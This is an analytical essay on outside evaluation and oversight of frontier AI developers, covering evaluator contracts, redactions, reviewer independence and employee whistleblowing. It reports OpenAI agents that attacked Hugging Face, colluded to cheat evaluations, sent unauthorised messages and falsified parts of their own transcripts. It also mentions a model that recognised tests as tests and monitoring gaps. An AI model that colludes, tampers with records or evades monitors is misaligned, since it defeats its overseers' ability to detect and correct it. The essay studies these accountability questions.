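Outside review of redactions works less well when the developer never puts the sensitive evidence in the report. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on, although much of it summarised evidence that Anthropic kept private. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A rule that covers only redactions would miss such omissions and might encourage developers to leave more out of the first draft.

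### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people who described the talks to Reuters said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

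Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

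Anthropic's reply is consistent with what the sources said, since it confirms that the company wanted approval over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's reply is harder to assess because much depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, that clause could give it almost as much control as a right to approve the whole report.

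A developer may not need to use its contractual rights to influence what evaluators publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said that some of their choices in drafting and redacting the report reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

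### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is creating three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face about a similar role.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. It also gave up the right to block METR's reports. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of its four evaluators a particular job, and the terms vary by evaluator. The table shows both companies' arrangements.

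| Arrangement | Scope | Team and duration | Excluded material | Contact with staff | Redactions and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow reviews; SecureBio is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Not reported | Receives less information than the higher tiers | Not reported | Anthropic must approve publication |
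| Anthropic, middle tier | Broader than the lowest tier | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; duration not reported | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Employees encouraged to share information as with colleagues | No approval needed; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
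| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; anything OpenAI considers infeasible, insecure or too valuable to share | Authorised employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
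| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Not reported | Other training runs, in the first phase | Not reported | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not reported | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has not approved | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Transluce can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
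| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying model internals | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Goodfire will publish some findings as the work continues, after redaction |

Anthropic's lowest tier is a kind of probation. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. A company can reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before trusting it with more. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsher report. Suppose evaluators wrote ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and the company blocked two of those three. The public would see eight reports, only one of them unfavourable, and might conclude that problems were much rarer than they were.

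The public description of Anthropic's redaction right is also imprecise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the redactions cover "areas such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture. The analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic removed from METR's November report doesn't sound like customer data or legal advice. The analysis may have revealed something about architecture, the list may include other categories, or different terms may have applied to that review. This uncertainty makes METR's freedom to challenge a redaction in public especially useful, because it gives readers some warning if Anthropic interprets the categories too broadly.

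METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower, but METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. It can use checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and records of OpenAI's monitoring to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. In this first phase, METR would have no access to the evidence if a different run produced the dangerous behaviour.

Goodfire's work is the least like an outside review. The company specialises in interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire can learn a great deal about a model by helping to fix it, but that role is also a reason to be cautious about treating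 the company as an independent judge of the result.

### Apollo's rule on what employees say

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars Apollo from publishing information it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

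For example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three weeks. Apollo could look for a three-week gap in the system's logs and, if it found one, report the failure without OpenAI's confirmation. If the logs were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI confirmed it, Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and therefore couldn't say whether models had attempted subversion during that period.

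The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for what it says. Financial auditors also ask a company's managers to confirm important facts in writing, but they treat the statement as an addition to other evidence. If managers refuse to provide it, an auditor may decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

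Apollo's rule is riskier for the person who speaks up. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and if only a few people knew about the monitoring failure, OpenAI could probably guess who told Apollo. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can discuss confidential matters with, and both sides must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an employee who wants to report something quietly would have good reason not to.

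OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that the attestation process gives them a way to use what they learn informally. This is better than an outright ban on publishing what staff say. But the engineer in the example would have to trust both Apollo and OpenAI.

### Altman's pledge and what OpenAI delivered

On 12 September, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, several safety researchers said the company had delivered much less.

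Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the four evaluators had very narrow scopes and only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might see staff discussing a problem that nobody mentioned in an interview. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

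Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He also called Altman's pledge an awkward overpromise that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he is hardly neutral, but the published terms support his main point.

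OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers used.

Ahmad may well be right about the depth of access. OpenAI is giving Apollo relevant code and data, reinforcement learning results that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and permission to query intermediate checkpoints. Most outside testers have had much less, and few people outside a developer could do Apollo's work without it. But Altman promised broader access. An employee who finds an odd result can usually ask whoever knows about it and follow it into another project, while Apollo needs OpenAI's agreement to go beyond the approved scope.

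In October, METR proposed that an outside evaluator should have roughly the access of an employee studying similar questions. This is a reasonable test, since even employees don't see everything. Anthropic calls METR's access employee-level but withholds model architecture. Its arrangement with METR still comes close to the standard, while OpenAI's agreements do not.

OpenAI did better on publication. It says none of the four evaluators needs approval for the full text of a report, whereas SecureBio needs such approval at Anthropic. But Mother Jones reported that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI disputes the claim.) Even evaluators that can publish freely may have too little access to find much.

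In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the evaluators, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. According to Infobae, he wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of training a single model.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

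Both men could be describing the same access. The largest training run is important to examine, but it is only one run, and Apollo's claims are much broader. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A clean result from part of one model's training would be weak evidence of how other models behaved when staff used them. Nightingale made a similar criticism in a memo, predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo isn't a second, independent criticism, but outside experts TechCrunch consulted also thought such limits would prevent Apollo from judging OpenAI's systems credibly.

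Neither OpenAI nor Apollo has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit is. OpenAI had said in September that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts. The two were still arguing over both more than two weeks after announcing their agreement.

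## Whether reviewers chosen by the company find and report its faults

There is good evidence that outside reviewers find things a company has missed or left out. It is harder to establish whether reviewers who hope to be invited back report those things freely, because readers can't easily tell a criticism that was softened from one that was mild to begin with. Evaluators do sometimes criticise the companies that choose them. Apollo's head of research criticised OpenAI in public within weeks of the company choosing Apollo as an evaluator, but his complaint was about access, not about faults in its models or safeguards.

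### Six days at OpenAI

In late July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. Two came from METR and the third was Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI planned for two days on its premises, but they spent six, over three visits, because the early records were too incomplete to support firm conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the evidence available on each visit. The investigators relied mainly on transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and on messages the agents had sent one another without authorisation.

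| Visit | Records available | What the reviewers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full set of messages came late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study the messages | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but from about 30% of their relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A detailed account, from more than 90% of the activity |

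On 3 August the reviewers asked for much broader records. They offered to go ahead without these records if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. During the second visit the reviewers traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them, and found that most of those agents were missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis, got the 30% figure, and invited the reviewers back to study a fuller set.

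The reviewers learned only during the extra visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts, the records an investigator depends on. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding this. Its own investigation was still under way, and it supplied more data when the reviewers pressed for it. But less persistent reviewers would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity.

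OpenAI and the outsiders both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages and the outsiders' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders added details about how the agents communicated, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They also quoted the agents' reasoning, which helps readers judge whether the agents knew they were doing something forbidden. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI quoted essentially none of it.

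Comparing the two reports probably understates the outside reviewers' contribution, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed the company's own analysis.

The inquiry was narrow, however. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its own investigation was adequate, or whether its planned fixes would help. The public therefore learned much more about the agents' faults than about the company's. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

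### METR checks Anthropic's reasoning

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports test a company's arguments more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several flaws in that survey.

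The most serious problem was the choice of answers. Employees who doubted that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months could only tick "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. All 16 would have ticked that box even if they had each put the chance at 40%, which is too high to be reassuring.

Anthropic followed up with only the five employees who had initially given a more worrying answer, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

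METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. But by then it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating research in an important field. METR published the review on 8 May, three months after the model's release. In a review before the launch, METR couldn't have used the model's public record, and might well have had to ask for more evidence or withhold its agreement.

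In its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from the same model, METR (2026) likewise accepted the overall conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It worried that the model had recognised some tests as tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Here too, METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

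Anthropic's conclusions may have been right, and nothing that has come out since suggests that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous than METR thought. In November METR also publicly disputed Anthropic's account of how fast its research was accelerating. A reviewer who depends on Anthropic could still be willing to criticise its arguments but not to reject its conclusions.

Anthropic planned to correct a miscounted answer in its survey result, so METR wrote one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction. It published both reviews and recommended the first. If it had published only the second, readers might never have learned about the error.

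### Biologists, government testers and rivals

SecureBio has reviewed models and evidence for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its pilot review for Anthropic was partly a trial of what an outside reviewer needs. *Review of the CB risk determination* assesses Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1. Citing SecureBio's report, it argues that an outside reviewer could reach public conclusions if given all the non-public data behind the company's judgement and answers to follow-up questions. It also points out that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks for Mythos 5.1, even though its own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence.

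OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test Astra. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its test and then got only four days, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

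With more time, reviewers can discover that a seemingly minor flaw is serious. In 2025, US government testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but kept working and found that attackers could. A team that had stopped after a few days could honestly have reported that the flaws were harmless.

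A rival developer has the skills and computing power to test a company's models, and a commercial reason to find faults. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models. Each had relaxed some safeguards so the other could examine its models more closely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its o3 to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks.

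Anthropic and OpenAI each published something unflattering about the other, as you would expect from commercial rivals. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic also rated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as aligned as well as its own models or better, which is better evidence of candour because it went against Anthropic's commercial interests.

But rivals are unreliable as regular testers. Each may go easy on the other, hoping for the same treatment, and neither wants to show an unreleased model to a competitor. The 2025 exchange covered only public models, and both companies had released newer ones by the time they published the results. Techzine adds that Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, although both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

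### Edits, redactions and a possible veto

The Hugging Face reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They gave OpenAI a private version of their report that quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, and the reviewers paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said so.

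This is unusually direct evidence of pressure on reviewers. They thought access was valuable for safety, and this influenced what they wrote even without threats or payment from OpenAI. Their candour makes it less likely that they hid a major finding. But readers can't tell which sentences they softened, or whether a reviewer with no interest in being invited back would have put something else first.

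In the LessWrong discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to investigate an air crash. The manufacturer helps with the technical work but doesn't control the final report.

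METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for their review of OpenAI's monitoring. The review overlapped with the Hugging Face inquiry and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The reviewers couldn't independently disclose those redactions, according to Reuters.

The same two organisations were therefore working for the public under two sets of rules, inside the same company and in the same summer. Their agreements let them tell readers about important redactions in one report but not in the other, so even an honest evaluator needs terms that allow this disclosure.

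METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's patches, and the summary gave other outsiders too little detail to check them easily.

Anthropic had even more power over METR's review of its February report, because it could veto publication. It made no redactions and let METR publish a review that called the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared, which made a veto more damaging to Anthropic. METR still wanted to get rid of such vetoes, and its October arrangement with Anthropic doesn't include one.

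### How a reviewer comes to depend on a company

A company can influence a review's result by choosing the reviewer, even if nobody lies. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious flaw at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If the company knows their reputations and picks the most optimistic, the public will hear 2%, although the average of the five estimates is 6%.

An evaluator that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy only commits it to "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive outside reviews of its Risk Reports, so a reviewer can't count on being asked again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce this dependence by requesting reviews itself, but according to thezvi, it hadn't done so for the August report.

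Reviewers who refuse a company's fees may still depend on it in other ways. The Hugging Face reviewers took no money from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run its models. Without the credits, they couldn't have read so many transcripts in six days. The model they used to read them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR said in another report that free computing and work with non-public models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

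An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is owned by Accenture, which also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to companies. NPR reported that neither firm acknowledged the potential conflict in its press releases. Even if Faculty's staff never think about these sales, Accenture would lose something by offending Anthropic. An American law passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, bars accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and a similar rule would be easy to write for AI evaluators.

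Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

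A rule against hiring anyone from a developer would exclude many of the best reviewers. A narrower rule could keep people from reviewing their own recent work, or require them to wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed. The waiting period would address a problem that disclosure can't solve, because a reviewer hoping for a job has nothing to disclose yet.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

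These conflicts of interest might have little effect on reviewers' reports if reviewers cared enough about their reputations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

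The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed rate from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

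Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors.

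The evidence from Gujarat is strong evidence that the way companies choose and pay auditors can corrupt their reports, but it may not carry over fully to AI. Gujarat's auditors sold a routine service to plants that were legally required to buy it and often wanted a lenient report. METR is a nonprofit with a public reputation, donors who care about safety, and a record of publishing criticism, so it seems much less likely to invent a result. Pressure on it would more plausibly affect the scope of its reviews, what they emphasize or what they leave out.

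AI evaluations are also harder to check than smokestack readings. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar results. If two evaluators give the same model scores of 57 and 61 on the same hacking tasks, one may have been dishonest, or one may have written better prompts. And there are far too few frontier models for anyone to spot a suspicious cluster of scores just below a threshold, as the researchers could with hundreds of plants.

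The researchers also introduced several reforms at once, so their experiment can't show how much each one helped. An AI developer that adopted only the cheapest reform couldn't expect the same result.

### Boeing's employees check Boeing's planes

Employees who review their own company's products can face undue pressure even when a regulator has the final say. The FAA, for example, authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. The Boeing employees had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

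Congressional investigators later found that at least four of these employees knew about a troubling 737 MAX simulator test and did not tell the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's new flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic.

METR's team at Anthropic is in a better position than Boeing's employees, because Anthropic doesn't employ them or decide their promotions, and they can tell the public what they find. A developer's own safety staff are more like Boeing's employees, as is, more unusually, a developer's own model when it acts as a reviewer. For the August Risk Report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code and had it write a review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters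 off*. Few outsiders have that much access, but a company that trains its own reviewer can offer little proof that the reviewer is independent.

Unlike METR, Boeing's staff had a regulator that could act on what they reported. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and banned Boeing's managers from interfering with their work. A government could similarly protect embedded evaluators, without employing them, by approving their appointment and forbidding the developer to remove them for an unwelcome finding.

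### Making reviewers less dependent

Random assignment would do the most to solve the problem of companies choosing their own reviewers. If an outside body picked each developer's evaluator at random from four qualified groups, each group could expect a quarter of the work however harsh its last report had been, so it would gain nothing by being lenient. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

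AI has far fewer qualified groups, and some specialise. A lottery would achieve little if it had only two biology teams to choose between. Any developer would also be reluctant to give its most sensitive records to a group it distrusted. The developer could have a limited right to reject an evaluator, for instance one that had recently worked for a close rival, but it would have to give its reasons to the body running the draw. Otherwise, it could keep rejecting evaluators until it got the one it wanted.

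With pooled payment, developers would pay into a common fund that pays evaluators at set rates. This would help most with firms that charge fees. For METR, the fund would also have to cover the computing it receives free. At $150 an hour, six people working full time for 11 weeks would cost about $396,000, roughly what the Hugging Face reviewers used in model credits in six days. If the fund paid only for labour, evaluators would still have to ask the developer for computing. The developer would also still control access to its unreleased models, so the rules would have to guarantee evaluators a minimum allowance in advance.

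Fixed terms would stop a company from ending a contract after a bad report. An evaluator with a three-year appointment has less to fear in its first year than one hired for a single review. By the third year it may be thinking about renewal, so a nonrenewable term offers better protection. Changing evaluators would lose some knowledge of the company, but a new team could start a few months before the old one leaves. Time limits aren't enough by themselves. Gujarat's rules already barred a plant from keeping the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and the auditors still misreported.

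Repeat checks are probably the easiest of these reforms to start with, because a developer can allow them while still choosing its main evaluator. Suppose a second team rechecks one review in five, chosen at random, and detects a serious omission 80% of the time. An evaluator that left something serious out of every review would have a 16% chance of being caught each time, and an 83% chance of being caught at least once in ten reviews (1 − 0.84¹⁰). That is a serious risk for an organisation that depends on its reputation. To treat honest evaluators fairly, the second team would have to distinguish concealed results from reasonable disagreements about method.

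The same team could check a company's repairs. A short return visit to OpenAI might have settled whether its monitoring patches worked. But a repeat check after an incident requires the original evidence, including the model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. These precautions were sensible for a dangerous model, but OpenAI could still let a second team run the encrypted copy in a sealed environment.

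## Whether employees can object and be heard

Employees usually learn about a problem before any outside reviewer does, and they can object while there is still time to delay a launch. But the people they would have to persuade often control their careers.

Suppose Priya, an engineer, thinks one attempt at each hacking task was too few to justify the hypothetical model's score of 57. She needs more tests to prove it, and the executives who want to launch the model decide whether she gets the computing power. They can also tell her that she hasn't seen all the evidence. If she persists, they can move her to other work or fire her. If she goes public, she can't share the confidential records, so outsiders have to weigh her word against the company's.

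Priya also owns shares. If she stays, she will receive another $3 million worth over the next three years, so a 20% chance of dismissal would cost her an average of $600,000 in shares alone. Even a successful objection could cost her money, because a delayed launch may reduce the value of her shares and her colleagues'. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some models were too dangerous to release. The same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The Axios report may not have caused the fall, but an employee thinking of talking to a reporter could easily have connected the two.

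Concentrated authority can occasionally help an objector, because a chief executive who is persuaded can quickly stop a launch alone. Staff also have a lot of power when nearly all of them agree. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. Two or three people who object to a launch have far less leverage.

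### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

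Their evidence was worrying but inconclusive. That cold launch had badly damaged the seals, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

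Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, the people who wanted to launch had to show it was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval didn't know that the engineers had objected.

An objection can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose objections to AI releases are right one time in ten, a two-week delay costs $100 million, and launching an unsafe model causes $5 billion in damage. Each delay would prevent an average of $500 million in damage, five times its cost. But if objectors had to prove the danger first, the company would reject nearly all of these objections, including many of the correct ones.

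People remember Challenger because the engineers were right, so it can't show how often objectors are right. But before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, engineers wanted images of possible damage to its wing, and investigators concluded that managers had again expected them to prove the shuttle was unsafe. NASA now funds its senior engineering authorities separately from the programmes they check, and staff can take a formal dissent up to the head of the agency.

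Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. New York Times journalists saw the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of their report.

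Better monitoring might well have helped. In late October OpenAI said its new monitors, tested on a replay of the attack, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI ran this test itself, after it knew what the attack looked like.

### Where staff can take an objection

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation of the framework through the company's published Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and correct any violation it confirms. This process is less useful to an employee who thinks a launch is dangerous even though it follows the framework.

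In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. Staff need that route because the officer helps decide on releases. Anthropic also said it wouldn't use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

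Staff at Google DeepMind can raise concerns through the general channels of its parent company, Alphabet, whose code of conduct forbids retaliation. The February 2025 edition of Google's Frontier Safety Framework does not describe a separate channel for objecting to a model's release.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to let safety staff report certain dangers anonymously, give those who report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. A director could still learn about an objection up to three months after it was raised, long after a launch.

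Under all of these arrangements, a launch can go ahead while the company investigates an objection, unless the objector persuades someone with the authority to stop it. A developer could instead promise that if a senior member of its safety staff objects in writing, it will delay the launch for five working days while the board's safety committee hears the objection. The five-day limit would address most of OpenAI's worry about a committee that could "filibuster".

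Some employees have gone to journalists instead. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people for its November article. Some insiders wanted to stop new training, and employees feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

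Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

After the news site Vox exposed the agreements, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company released former employees from their promises. But the threat alone could have silenced people, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was content or had agreed to keep quiet. Some former employees now worked on AI policy or safety testing, so the agreements could also restrict people whose job was to judge AI companies.

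In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, often called the Right to Warn letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

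Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That is a reasonable objection to using the letter as evidence about OpenAI's conduct. But the lack of detail is hardly surprising, since the signatories were complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

Others left. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI were still there. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up".

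### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024 OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

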